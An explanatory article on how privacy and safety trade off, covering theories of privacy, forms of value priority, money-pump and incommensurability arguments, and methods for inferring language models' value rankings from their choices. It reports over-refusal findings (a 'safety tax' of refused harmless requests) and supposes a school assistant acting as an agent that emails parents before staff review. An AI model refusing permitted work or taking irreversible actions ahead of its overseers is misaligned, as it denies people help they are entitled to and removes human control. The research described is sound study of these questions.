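# Trade-offs Between Privacy, Safety and Other Values in Language Model Judgements, Compared with Human Populations

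## How privacy and safety come into conflict

Values are things people consider worth protecting or promoting, such as privacy, safety, honesty and autonomy. Two values conflict when no available option fully serves both, so whoever decides has to make a trade-off, giving up some of one to gain more of the other. Privacy and safety often conflict because the information someone needs to prevent harm is often information that another person wants to keep from them. Doctors, teachers and police officers have long faced such cases. People now also bring them to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and researchers have begun to compare the models' choices with those of human populations.

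Suppose a school gives its pupils a messaging service with a built-in language model assistant. A pupil's private messages to a friend suggest that the pupil has been harming herself, and the assistant, which has found them, must advise staff whether to tell her parents. Telling them may bring help quickly, but it reveals something she confided to one person, and she may stop confiding in anyone. Keeping quiet respects her confidence but leaves her at risk of further injury. Options in between, such as having a counsellor talk to her first, each give up a little privacy and a little safety.

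### What counts as privacy, and what counts as safety

Philosophers disagree about how to define privacy, and the accounts collected in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy* differ on when the pupil loses it. Many writers define privacy as control over information. In 1967, Alan Westin defined it as the claim of a person or group to decide when, how and how far others learn about them. On this account, the pupil loses privacy when the assistant reads a message meant for a friend, and loses more if the school tells her parents against her wishes. Lundgren objects that defining privacy as control also implies that she lost some by writing to the friend, since she gave someone access to what she wanted to keep private.

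Other writers understand privacy as freedom from observation, or more broadly as limits on access to a person. Ruth Gavison held that someone has perfect privacy when she is completely inaccessible to others. The standard counterexample is a person who has fallen into a crevasse, since nobody would say he enjoys privacy even though he is inaccessible. Still, observation can be harmful in itself. Stanley Benn pointed out that having to see one's conduct through another's eyes can change one's view of it. A pupil who knows that software scans her messages may write differently even if it never flags her.

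Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, tied privacy to the norms of particular contexts, such as medicine, schooling or friendship. Under her theory, now a common standard for evaluating flows of personal data, privacy is the appropriate flow of personal information, and a flow is appropriate when it conforms to the legitimate norms of its context. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, lists five things that a complete norm must specify: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the "transmission principle", or the terms on which the information passes. Malkin (2023), in an introduction to the theory, gives consent, advance notice and a court order as examples of these terms.

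In two of Malkin's examples, people expect a teacher to share a pupil's grades with the pupil's guardians, and they expect a therapist to keep a patient's mental state private unless the therapist believes the patient is in danger. The school case resembles the first example in who shares the information and who receives it, but the information is about mental state, as in the second. People may well expect the school to follow the same rule as the therapist.

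Nissenbaum defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information, so a school that tells parents their child is in real danger has not breached the pupil's privacy if telling them is appropriate. She argues that people who speak of trading privacy for security or convenience almost always mean that information must flow, and so have implicitly defined privacy as stopping the flow. One of her examples of an appropriate flow is citizens reporting their earnings to the tax authority, which involves no loss of privacy. Anyone who writes a survey question with "protect privacy" and "protect safety" as opposites has assumed the definition she rejects. A respondent who thinks parents ought to know about such dangers may tick "safety" without believing that the pupil's privacy has suffered.

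Contextual integrity may not remove the conflict. James Rule, a critic cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, replies that the norms in any area of life are volatile and contested, especially where practices change fast. Judith DeCew adds that a context can have bad norms, as the traditional family did. Malkin concedes that several norms may apply at once and contradict one another. For new flows of information, which have no settled norm, he describes a procedure: consider the interests of the people affected, then broader ethical and political values, then the purposes of the context. A school with an assistant that reads messages is one such case, and its staff would still have to weigh values at the second step.

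When people weigh safety against privacy, safety means protecting people from harm. AI researchers also use the word for a property of a system. In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) count a system as safe to the extent that it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned, undesirable harms. The school's assistant could be unsafe in this sense because it leaks messages to strangers, a failure unrelated to how it weighs a pupil's wellbeing against keeping her confidences.

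### Whose privacy and whose safety

In the school case as it stands, the disclosure would protect the same pupil whose privacy it would take away. Overriding someone's wishes for her own good is paternalism, and the usual argument against it is that competent people should be free to take their own risks. That argument is weaker for a pupil because of her age, but it still has some force. Malkin notes in his list of transmission principles that a parent's consent commonly stands in for the child's when the information is about a minor, but here the parents are the people she is keeping the secret from.

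If the pupil instead writes that she plans to injure a classmate, her privacy conflicts with the classmate's safety, and the question is whether the school has a duty to warn. She can no longer say that the risk is hers to take, because the classmate could be hurt and has no part in the decision. Feminist writers have debated the domestic version of this conflict for decades. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Catharine MacKinnon held that appeals to privacy cover up violence against women in the home and encourage the state not to intervene. Anita Allen accepted that privacy can shield abuse, but answered that rejecting it altogether would open every household to complete scrutiny. Their dispute also bears on the original case, because if the parents are causing the pupil's distress, telling them may put her in more danger. There are then safety reasons both for and against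 telling them.

Surveillance sets everyone's privacy against public safety. The school had to decide to have all pupils' messages read before the assistant could find anyone at risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 of 1,000 pupils are at serious risk, and that the assistant catches 9 of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. Staff would then read the messages of about 59 pupils, including about 50 who were not at serious risk. If privacy means freedom from observation, the pupils who were never flagged lose some of it too.

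Philosophers disagree sharply about whether security should override privacy. In an exchange described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kenneth Himma argues that security always takes priority because it is fundamental to survival, while privacy only serves other rights. Adam Moore replies that privacy protects people against tyrannical excess. His answer partly relies on Himma's own concern for security, since people under unchecked surveillance are not secure either. Nissenbaum called public surveillance an injustice "and even tyranny". Malkin, using Nissenbaum's theory, nonetheless allows that notifying health officials to stop an outbreak early could outweigh one patient's interest in privacy.

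A person can favour telling the parents and warning the classmate but oppose reading everybody's messages, without contradicting themselves. A finding that a group or model "puts safety above privacy" is therefore hard to interpret unless we know which of these conflicts the questions described.

### How a language model produces a choice

A language model handles text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. It computes a probability for every possible next token, based on the text so far. The software running the model picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The software usually picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, which is called sampling. Suppose the staff ask for a one-word answer, and the model gives "tell" a probability of 0.7 and "wait" a probability of 0.3. With sampling, about seven answers in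 ten will be "tell".

A setting called temperature changes the odds. If the model gives token *i* a raw score *z*ᵢ, the probability of that token at temperature *T* is

exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*),

where the sum runs over all candidate tokens. At *T* = 1 the odds in the example stay at 0.7 to 0.3. At *T* = 0.5 the probability of "tell" rises to about 0.84. As *T* approaches zero the likeliest token wins every time, and a hundred repetitions give a hundred answers of "tell". An experimenter who saw only those hundred answers could not know that the model had leaned towards "tell" by no more than 7 to 3.

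Sampling is the main reason the same question can get different answers. Many current models also write out their reasoning before answering, and one randomly chosen word early on can change the reasoning that follows. Even at temperature zero, tiny rounding differences on the provider's machines may change which word is chosen when two are almost equally likely.

The probabilities come from training. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across a huge body of text, whose authors disagreed about what parents should know. They then collect people's ratings of competing answers and adjust the model to make answers like the preferred ones more probable. Some also write rules or principles and train the model on answers checked against them. If the assistant firmly recommends telling the parents, the cause may be a written rule about self-harm, the raters' preferences or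 the original text, and readers can't tell which from the answer alone.

It also matters what the staff ask the model to produce. A judgement is a verdict on which option is better, like an answer to a questionnaire. Advice goes to someone who will decide, and it can include a request for more facts or an option that nobody listed, such as asking the pupil whom she would be willing to tell. Developers can also set the assistant up as an agent, a model that can use tools by itself, and it might then email the parents before any member of staff has read the messages. A wrong answer on a questionnaire hurts nobody, and a teacher who knows the family can discard bad advice, but the school cannot recall the email. A model may act differently as an agent than its judgements suggest, so researchers have to test its judgements and actions separately.

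### Trade-offs between test scores

Engineers use "trade-off" in a different sense, to mean that systems that score better on one test tend to score worse on another. For example, *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, August 2026) ran 121 language models through 46 tests, grouped the results into nine scores out of 100, and looked at which scores rise and fall together. The safety alignment score measures how reliably a model recognises and mitigates harmful content. Another score measures resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's restrictions. The Over Refusal score is higher when a model refuses fewer harmless requests.

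Models that resisted jailbreaks better tended to refuse more harmless requests. Deniz and colleagues call these extra refusals a safety tax. The correlation between jailbreak resistance and Over Refusal, where a higher score means fewer harmless requests refused, was −0.39 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.54 to −0.20). The correlation between safety alignment and Over Refusal was weaker, at −0.22. Claude 3.5 Haiku, last tested in November 2025, scored 99.3 on safety alignment and 67.2 on Over Refusal, so it refused roughly one harmless request in three. GPT-4o, tested in the same month, scored 94.4 on Over Refusal but only 51.4 on jailbreak resistance. The relationship is loose, since a correlation of −0.39 accounts for about 15 per cent of the variation. GPT-5 mini, for example, scored 90.2 on jailbreak resistance and 87.9 on Over Refusal.

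Privacy was only weakly correlated with the other eight scores. The correlations averaged 0.13 in absolute value, and six of the eight were not statistically significant. The clearest exception was safety alignment, which had a positive correlation of 0.38 with privacy. These correlations alone would suggest that privacy and safety do not conflict.

The tests do not measure how a model trades privacy against safety. The privacy score averages four tests: whether a model reproduces email addresses from the Enron company archive, whether it regenerates names, dates and places from European human rights judgments, whether it declines to give out items such as bank details, and how closely its ratings of privacy scenarios match human labels. A model can do well on all four and on every safety test without having to give up one value for the other. Deniz and colleagues also ran each prompt only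 once, at temperature zero for every test except one that needed varied answers. This is a reasonable way to score systems, but it cannot show how close any single choice was.

Better engineering can weaken a trade-off between scores. Deniz and colleagues attribute the safety tax to blunt refusal training, and they cite DeepSeek-R1, which scored 84.7 on privacy and 91.5 on Over Refusal. They also report that privacy scores fell 21.7 points from GPT-4o to "GPT-5", but the newer model was GPT-5 mini, so its smaller size may explain part of the drop. Better engineering would not remove the school's decision, because the parents will either learn of the messages or not.

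Researchers can easily confuse the two sorts of trade-off. If the assistant refuses to discuss self-harm at all, the parents learn nothing, and a researcher who records only whether the parents were told will count an over-cautious refusal as a choice to protect privacy.

Choosing a model involves value judgements. Deniz and colleagues re-ranked the fifteen leading models under six sets of weights, meant for uses such as healthcare, customer service and coding. Four different models came first under at least one set, and GPT-4o ranged from first to fourteenth. A school that chooses its assistant by such a weighted score has fixed, before any pupil writes a message, how many points of privacy it will give up for a point of safety.

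## What it means to rank one value above another

Someone who says that safety comes before privacy could mean several things, and the differences show when the danger is small. Suppose the school's staff can estimate the chance that the pupil will come to serious harm if they keep her secret, and that the chance is 1 per cent in one version of her case, 10 per cent in a second and 60 per cent in a third. These figures, like the others in the school example, are invented.

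### Five forms of priority

The least informative kind of ranking is a plain ordering, which puts safety above privacy but doesn't specify by how much. It settles a conflict only when the stakes on each side are about equal, and it gives the staff no way to tell when they are. If the risk of injury is 60 per cent, they would probably agree that the danger is at least as grave as the breach of confidence, and so they would tell her parents. If the risk is 1 or 10 per cent, the loss of privacy is certain but the injury is unlikely, and the ordering doesn't settle whether they should tell her parents.

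Under lexical priority, any gain on the higher value outweighs every loss on the lower one. The name comes from dictionaries, where every word beginning with A precedes every word beginning with B, whatever letters follow. James Griffin called this relation "trumping" (Andersson and Hsieh, 2025, *Incommensurable Values*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). If safety has lexical priority, the staff tell the parents at 1 per cent, and would do so even at one in a million. Privacy matters only if telling makes no difference to safety, which hardly ever happens. If privacy has lexical priority instead, they stay silent even at 60 per cent.

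*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) describes a person whose preferences work this way. She would rather have two candy bars than one, but she will not accept any risk of sudden death, however tiny, to get the second bar. Gustafsson objects that she will give up a fixed benefit for an arbitrarily small reduction in risk. He grants that this argument is less conclusive than his others.

Defenders of lexical rules can make them more plausible by narrowing what the higher value covers. John Rawls gave a list of basic liberties, rather than liberty in general, priority over economic gains. Davenport (1996), in *A Critique of Rawls's Arguments for the Lexical Priority of Liberties*, holds that even a liberty such as freedom of speech has a limited scope.

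An exchange rate states how much of one value a chooser will give up for a unit of another. The staff could write theirs as a rule:

disclose if *p* × *s* × *w*ₛ > *l* × *w*ₚ

Here *p* is the probability of harm, *s* its severity, *l* the privacy the pupil loses, and *w*ₛ and *w*ₚ the weights of safety and privacy. If severity is 100, the privacy loss is 5, and both weights are 1, the left side is 1, 10 and 60 in the three versions and the right side is 5. The staff therefore keep the secret at 1 per cent and tell at 10 and 60. The break-even probability is *l* × *w*ₚ / (*s* × *w*ₛ), or 5 per cent. A colleague who gives privacy three times the weight breaks even at 15 per cent and would keep the secret at 10. Only the ratio of the weights matters, since doubling both leaves the break-even probability the same.

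The rule assumes that telling the parents removes the danger completely. If telling them would only cut the risk from 10 per cent to 6, *p* should be the reduction, 0.04. The left side then falls to 4, and the staff should keep the secret after all.

A threshold rule gives privacy priority until the danger reaches a fixed level, and safety priority from there on. In Malkin's example, people expect therapists to follow roughly this kind of rule. Griffin described a related idea, "discontinuity", in which, once we have enough of one value, any amount of another outranks any further amount of the first. With the threshold at 25 per cent, the staff keep the secret when the risk is 1 or 10 per cent and tell when it is 60. The exchange-rate rule also has a tipping point, but it moves with the stakes. If the staff could halve the privacy loss by telling only one trusted parent, the tipping point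 would fall from 5 per cent to 2.5, while the threshold would stay at 25. A fixed threshold has the advantage that pupils can learn it in advance, but it means treating a risk of 24 per cent quite differently from one of 26.

W. D. Ross, in *The Right and the Good* (1930), listed several "prima facie" duties, among them keeping promises, helping others and not injuring them. Each one binds us unless it conflicts with a weightier duty. Ross gave no general formula for deciding which duty is weightier, so we have to judge by looking at the whole situation. On this view the staff would ordinarily keep quiet at 1 per cent and tell at 60. At 10 per cent the answer could depend on whether a teacher had promised the pupil confidentiality, or whether her parents were the cause of her distress, so it could differ between two pupils facing the same risk. Ross also thought that overriding a duty does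 not cancel it, so staff who broke a promise to the pupil would owe her something to make up for it.

| Form of priority | 1% | 10% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ordering, safety first | No verdict | No verdict | Tell, if the stakes seem comparable |
| Lexical priority for safety | Tell | Tell | Tell |
| Exchange rate, break-even at 5% | Keep the secret | Tell | Tell |
| Threshold at 25% | Keep the secret | Keep the secret | Tell |
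| Case by case | Usually keep the secret | Depends on the details | Usually tell |

Nearly everyone will answer "tell" in the 60 per cent case, so that case alone reveals almost nothing about which form of priority a person holds. The 1 per cent case separates the lexical rule from the exchange rate, and the 10 per cent case separates the exchange rate from the threshold.

### Transitivity, completeness and the money pump

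A person's preferences rank a set of options from best to worst, possibly with ties, if they are complete and transitive. They are complete if, for any two options, she either prefers one or finds them equally good. They are transitive if, whenever she finds A at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, she also finds A at least as good as C.

People can easily violate transitivity by accident. Suppose the head teacher has to choose among three contracts for the messaging service. The supplier scans nothing under contract A, scans for a short list of phrases under B, and scans everything under C. When two contracts differ only slightly in safety, the head chooses the more private one, so he prefers A to B and B to C. But the difference in safety between A and C is too large for him to ignore, so he prefers C to A, which makes his preferences circular.

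The money-pump argument is meant to show that such circular preferences are irrational. The supplier lets the head swap A for C, then C for B, and then charges a small fee to swap B for A. The head prefers the new contract each time, so he ends up with his original contract and less money. In Gustafsson's version, a dean extracts $60 from a new professor by leading him through a circle of three job offers.

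This simple pump fails against anyone who looks ahead. A head who knows that all three offers are coming knows that if he accepts the second, he will buy A back at the end. He prefers C to paying for A, so he takes the first swap, stops there and loses nothing. Gustafsson therefore changes the order of the offers. The supplier first asks for a fee to go away and leave the head with A. If the head refuses, the supplier offers B in exchange for A, and if he refuses that too, C in exchange for A. The head reasons backwards. At the last offer he would take C over A, so at the middle one he is choosing between B and C, and would take B. At the start he is therefore choosing between B and paying to keep A. If the fee is small enough he pays, although he could have kept A for free by refusing every offer.

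The argument needs these premises:

1. If someone prefers X to Y, she prefers it by some margin, so there is a small price she would pay to have X instead of Y.
2. It is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for nothing.
3. A rational person predicts her own later choices and takes them into account, at least as long as she has not yet chosen irrationally.
4. What it is rational to choose at any point depends only on the options still open, and not on past plans or lost opportunities.
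5. The sequence of offers is possible.
6. If a set of preferences would force someone into irrationality in any possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation.

Gustafsson uses the sixth premise to answer the objection that nobody meets suppliers like this. He takes the possible loss of money as a sign that circular preferences are themselves faulty, and does not claim that the loss is likely.

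The main objection is to the fourth premise. A resolute head could decide at the outset to refuse every offer, and then do so. Gustafsson replies that when the last offer came, this head would prefer C to A, so refusing would go against his own preference. If making the plan had changed his preferences, they would no longer be circular, and the argument would have succeeded. Defenders of resolute choice can answer that having made a plan is sometimes a reason to keep to it. Gustafsson thinks a past decision alone gives no such reason. His reply is persuasive for a private plan about contracts. A promise to the pupils that nobody would scan their messages would be different, because breaking it would wrong them, and the head would then be comparing different options from the ones he started with.

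Even if the classic money-pump argument succeeds, it does not fully establish that preferences must be transitive. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, points out that it covers only cycles of strict preference. For example, someone who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, may be indifferent within each pair and still prefer three lumps to one. Her preferences are intransitive but contain no such cycle. Gustafsson has extended the argument to these cases by adding premises, including completeness.

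Choices between *values* can also form a cycle even when the underlying preferences are consistent. Suppose a teacher gives safety, privacy and honesty equal weight and faces three cases. The first sets 5 units of safety against 3 of privacy, the second 5 of privacy against 3 of honesty, and the third 5 of honesty against 3 of safety. She favours safety over privacy, privacy over honesty, and honesty over safety. No one could exploit her through a series of trades, because the rates at which she trades one value for another never change. An observer who inferred a ranking of values from these choices without recording the stakes would wrongly call her inconsistent.

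### Values that may have no common scale

Completeness is the more controversial condition. Isaiah Berlin argued that people have many ultimate values, such as liberty and equality, and that these can conflict with no single formula to resolve them. This view, called value pluralism, does not by itself show that some pairs of options cannot be ranked. For example, a person who cares about both taste and price can still prefer one lunch to another.

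Joseph Raz gave a more direct argument, which Ruth Chang later named the small-improvement argument. In his example, someone has to choose between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would have to be better than the musical one, but it does not seem to be. So neither career is better, and they are not equal. Andersson and Hsieh call values or options related in this way incommensurable.

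The staff could be in the same position. Telling the parents today may seem neither better nor worse to them than having a counsellor speak to the pupil first. If a nurse whom the family trusts could call the parents, that would be a better way of telling them, but the staff might still be unable to rank it above the counsellor. In that case, the original two options were not tied, because any small improvement to one of two tied options makes it better than the other.

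Some philosophers reply that the staff merely lack knowledge, and would see which option was better if they knew more. Others suggest that "better" is vague, as "bald" is, so that in borderline cases it is neither true nor false that one option is better. Gustafsson (2013) argues that the small-improvement argument fails because some of its comparisons might be indeterminate in this way. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, accepts the argument but holds that the options can still be compared, through a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". Her best-known case compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to someone plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor, and Chang thinks that one small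 step cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too. Critics dispute that step, which resembles the argument that losing a single hair can never make a man bald.

Another of Raz's arguments bears more closely on confidences. Most people would be indignant if a stranger offered them money to leave their spouse for a month. Raz held that refusing to compare companionship with money is part of what it takes to have that kind of relationship. He did not conclude that companionship is worth more, because people who give it up for money would then be acting against reason. One could say the same of friendship, since few people would confide in a friend who would sell their secrets for enough money. Chang objects that Raz's argument makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

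Choosing one option does not require judging it better, although common sense suggests that the staff must have decided which value mattered more when they chose whether to tell the parents. Amartya Sen distinguished choosing an option that is at least as good as every other from choosing one that is merely no worse than any other. On the second standard, the staff may reasonably pick either of two incommensurable options, and their choice reveals no exchange rate. Chang rejects that standard and thinks a justified choice needs some positive relation between the options, though parity will do. The common-sense view is stronger for repeated choices. If the staff kept secrets at low risk and told at high risk, year after year, it would be hard to believe that they had no view of how privacy and safety compared. Repeating a single decision with a small improvement to one option can help distinguish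 indifference from incommensurability, because people who were indifferent should all choose the improved option, while people who found the two incommensurable may not.

Incommensurable options also raise a problem like the money pump. A person may reasonably leave music for a slightly worse legal career, then leave that for a slightly worse career in music, and end up worse off than when she began. John Broome answers that she may change her mind if she rejects her earlier choice, but cannot endorse both choices at once. Gustafsson argues that a suitable series of offers can force a loss on anyone with gaps in her preferences. His case is weaker here than it was against cyclic preferences because, as he acknowledges, someone who sticks to her first choice between two unranked careers never acts against a preference. He doubts, however, that abandoning that choice would be irrational.

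Courts have to decide such conflicts and give reasons. *Incomparable values in adjudication* (2025) suggests that judges can do so without ranking the values, by asking whether each reason is strong enough for someone to object to a principle permitting the decision. If the risk is 1 per cent, a pupil could strongly object to a rule that let staff reveal her secrets, but her objection looks much weaker if the risk is 60 per cent.

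### Balancing liberty against security

In politics, people usually picture such conflicts as a pair of scales, with liberty in one pan and security in the other. This picture applies an exchange-rate rule to a whole country. Jeremy Waldron criticised it in *Security and Liberty* (2003), reprinted in *Civil Rights and Security* (2017). He noted that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, people generally accepted that some loss of civil liberties was inevitable, and he attributed this partly to defeatism, since states are always looking to limit liberty.

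One of Waldron's objections is that the word "we" in "we must give up some liberty" hides whose liberty is lost. A majority may gain security while a minority bears most of the searches and detentions. The same problem arises in the school, where the pupils whom the assistant wrongly flags lose privacy so that nine others might be safer. A single total for the school would not show this. Waldron also asked whose security increases. *Safety and Security* (Waldron, 2012) distinguishes the security of a state from the security of its ordinary citizens, and a measure could improve the first without improving the second.

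He also doubted that the gain is always real. After an attack, people want their government to do something, and a restriction can satisfy them without making another attack less likely. Like Adam Moore, he worried that officials would abuse the power a restriction gives them. A deeper objection, one of principle, is that rights are supposed to protect people against being sacrificed for general advantage, and a right that gives way whenever the advantage is large enough does not offer much protection.

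Daniel Solove, in *Nothing to Hide* (2011), criticised people for weighing the whole benefit of a surveillance programme against privacy, as though the only alternative were to abolish it. Usually the choice is whether to run it with oversight, such as warrants. Suppose that scanning finds nine of the school's ten pupils at risk, and would find eight if a counsellor had to approve each reading. Doing without the counsellor finds one more pupil, and only that benefit should be weighed against the extra loss of privacy. Solove also thought that judges defer too readily to officials about what works, and that they count privacy as one individual's interest against everyone's safety. Privacy is good for society too, so it loses too often when judges count it this way.

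Some writers reject the idea of balancing security against other values because they think security comes first. In *How Terrorism Upsets Liberty*, Meisels (2005) compares the relation between safety and liberty to a social contract that people enter for the sake of their safety. On this view, safety is a precondition of liberty, so there is nothing to balance. Kenneth Himma similarly argues that security is fundamental to survival. Both arguments show that people need some security before they can enjoy anything else, but not that every further increase in security should take priority over other values. They therefore support a minimum threshold of security better than they support lexical priority.

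The best defence of balancing is that a government that rejects the metaphor must still decide how many messages to read, and any answer implies some view of how much privacy a given gain in safety is worth. Brookings' *Against a Crude Balance* observes that people who reject the image keep returning to it in their own arguments, most vividly over surveillance. Cass Sunstein's version of balancing tries to answer the critics. As Sagar explains in *Who Holds the Balance*, Sunstein wants governments to use cost–benefit analysis so that they judge a threat by its true probability, not one inflated by public fear. He also wants courts to insist that legislatures approve restrictions on liberty, and to be sceptical of restrictions that fall on particular groups.

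Most of Waldron's and Solove's complaints are compatible with the staff's formula. A measure that brings no real safety has a *p* of zero, and Solove's point about oversight changes which options the staff compare. Complaints about distribution are harder to accommodate, because the formula adds up gains and losses without regard to who bears them. Sunstein deals with this by adding a separate rule for the courts, and so concedes that weighing totals is not enough.

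### Refusing the exchange

All these disputes assume that people are willing to weigh one value against another, but sometimes they are not. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as having infinite or transcendent significance, which rules out comparing it with ordinary goods. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, such as a life against money, while a tragic trade-off sets two sacred values against each other, such as one life against another.

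In one of their experiments, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital director. In the taboo version, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant to save Johnny, aged five, or on equipment and salaries. In the tragic version, he had to choose which of two dying boys would get the only available liver. Some participants read that Robert found the decision easy and made it quickly, and others read that he thought about it for a long time. All participants then rated the decision and their feelings about it, and the researchers combined these ratings into an outrage score from 1 to 7.

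In the taboo version, outrage averaged 5.41 when Robert chose the hospital's other needs and 2.45 when he saved Johnny. In the tragic version, it hardly mattered which boy he saved (3.72 and 3.81). More surprisingly, long deliberation lowered outrage from 4.37 to 3.18 in the tragic version but raised it from 3.23 to 4.48 in the taboo version. Even when Robert saved Johnny in the taboo version, outrage was 3.43 if he had hesitated and 1.51 if he had not. Participants seem to have objected to his considering the exchange at all, much as Raz's spouse would.

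Communities differ over which exchanges are taboo. In another experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, student activists judged proposals such as buying and selling votes, body organs or adoption rights. Conservatives, liberals and socialists were outraged, but libertarians hardly minded. The comparison involved only 12 libertarians and 14 socialists, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Tetlock (2003) also reports, in *Thinking the unthinkable*, that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once someone presents it as routine or tragic. Parents might refuse to discuss selling their children's messages to pay for a school's software, yet accept that staff should read the same messages to prevent a suicide.

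A person who refuses to rank two values may give one of them lexical priority, may think the two incommensurable, or may find the question offensive. How a researcher treats refusals can decide the result. Suppose 100 people consider whether a school should tell parents what their child said in confidence, and 42 say yes, 28 say no and 30 refuse to weigh a child's confidence against anything. Leaving out the refusals gives a 60 per cent majority for telling the parents, but counting them as votes for privacy reduces support to 42 per cent. If the people who refuse hold the child's confidence sacred, leaving them out removes those who value privacy most and treats the rest as the whole population.

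Forcing respondents to choose avoids missing answers, but their choices may not reflect preferences they would act on. A refusal to choose also doesn't show that someone would never make the exchange. Tetlock and colleagues note that when a community claims to give a value infinite weight, it is stating a preference that its members' actual choices may contradict. For example, a parent who says that no risk to a child is acceptable will probably still drive her to school, despite the risk of a crash.

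## Inferring a language model's value ranking from its choices

People's choices often differ from the values they profess, and so do those of language models. Researchers who want to know how a model ranks values therefore usually give it dilemmas and record which options it picks. The full procedure has five steps:

1. Write dilemmas in which two values conflict, such as the school's decision whether to tell the pupil's parents.
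2. Label the value behind each option. In the school case, telling might count as safety and keeping the secret as privacy.
3. Put each dilemma to the model, ideally several times and with the options in both orders, and collect its choices.
4. Count how often each value wins against each of the others.
5. Fit a scale by giving each value a single score, so that the scores reproduce the counts as closely as possible.

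### From wins to a scale

Chiu, Jiang and Choi (2024), in *DailyDilemmas*, took the first four steps with models that are now several generations old. GPT-4 wrote more than 50,000 dilemmas, each starting from an everyday action such as eating food one dislikes. It also described a bad outcome for each option and listed the people involved and the values at stake. The researchers kept 1,360 dilemmas, 80 on each of 17 topics, which covered 301 values, and put them to six models. For each value, they counted the times a model chose in its favour and subtracted the times the model chose against it.

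Adjusted for how often each value came up, the balance for truthfulness was −9.7 per cent for Mixtral-8x7B and +9.4 per cent for GPT-4-turbo. All six models tended to neglect safety compared with other human needs. GPT-4-turbo favoured transparency over privacy, although OpenAI's published principles include protecting people's privacy.

Subtracting losses from wins ignores what each value was up against. Privacy could do well simply because most of the dilemmas set it against something minor, like politeness. The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this. It gives each value a score θ and assumes that the probability of A winning against B depends only on the difference between their scores:

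P(A beats B) = exp(θ_A) / (exp(θ_A) + exp(θ_B))

The Bradley–Terry model applies the formula that turns token scores into probabilities at temperature 1 to two candidates. Two values with equal scores each win half the time, and a value one point ahead wins 73 per cent of the time. A computer finds the scores that make the observed choices most probable, so a value that beats strong rivals scores higher than one with the same record against weak rivals. Elo ratings in chess use the same formula in different units.

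Suppose a model favours safety over privacy in 70 per cent of cases, and privacy over autonomy in 60 per cent. The odds are 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, for the first pair and 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, for the second. On a single scale these odds multiply, so the odds of safety beating autonomy should be 3.5 to 1, which is a probability of about 78 per cent. If safety beats autonomy only 55 per cent of the time, no three scores can match all three results. With equal numbers of each kind of case, the best compromise is some way off every time:

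| Comparison | Observed | Best single scale |
|---|---|---|
| Safety beats privacy | 70% | 62% |
| Privacy beats autonomy | 60% | 52% |
| Safety beats autonomy | 55% | 63% |

The majority choices are still transitive here, since safety usually beats both other values and privacy usually beats autonomy. But one number per value can't reproduce how often each one wins. A mismatch this large would arise by chance about three or four times in a thousand with 100 cases of each kind, but about one time in five with 20.

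A scale of values may fit a model's choices poorly because the model weighs safety differently in different settings. It may also fit poorly because the dilemmas about autonomy happen to involve smaller dangers, which can make a model with constant weights look inconsistent. Even a scale that fits well doesn't show how much of one value the model would give up for another, because the scores depend on how serious the dangers were in that set of dilemmas.

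### Questionnaires, forced choices and free text

The easiest way to get a ranking is to ask the model about the values by name. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) drew 16 values from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. They then put 1,200 questions to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, asking, for example, which of two values was more important to uphold. The questions covered every pair in both orders and in five wordings. Nobody has to label which value each option represents, but the questions describe no stakes, so it is unclear what kind of conflict the answers apply to.

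The same two models also chose between actions in dilemmas. Both had ranked privacy 14th of 16 values in the questionnaire, but their choices in the dilemmas ranked it first. The correlation between each model's two rankings was slightly negative, at −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Chiu and colleagues call the choices in dilemmas "revealed preferences", which overstates the evidence because the models only said what they would do in invented situations.

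*Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used 5,728 dilemmas that people had posted on four Reddit advice forums. These are more realistic than stories written by a model. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash had to pick one of two options without explaining why, which made their choices easy to count. For each pair of values, the researchers calculated a win rate by dividing the number of times a model favoured the first value by the number of dilemmas containing both. They then averaged each value's win rates against the other values.

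Position bias can distort such counts, though 92.5 per cent of these choices stayed the same when the researchers swapped the options. A forced choice also rules out compromises, such as having a counsellor speak to the pupil first. Because the models ran at temperature zero, a slight leaning would have looked the same as a firm preference.

Free text lets a model compromise, ask a question or refuse, as it could with a real user, but researchers then have to score the answer. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) found in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* that asking a model judge directly for a number was unreliable. Instead, they had Claude 4 Opus describe a range of possible answers to each question, from strongly favouring a value (6) to strongly opposing it (0). A model judge then matched each real answer to the nearest description. The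 judge scored each answer separately for the two values, so an answer could score well on both.

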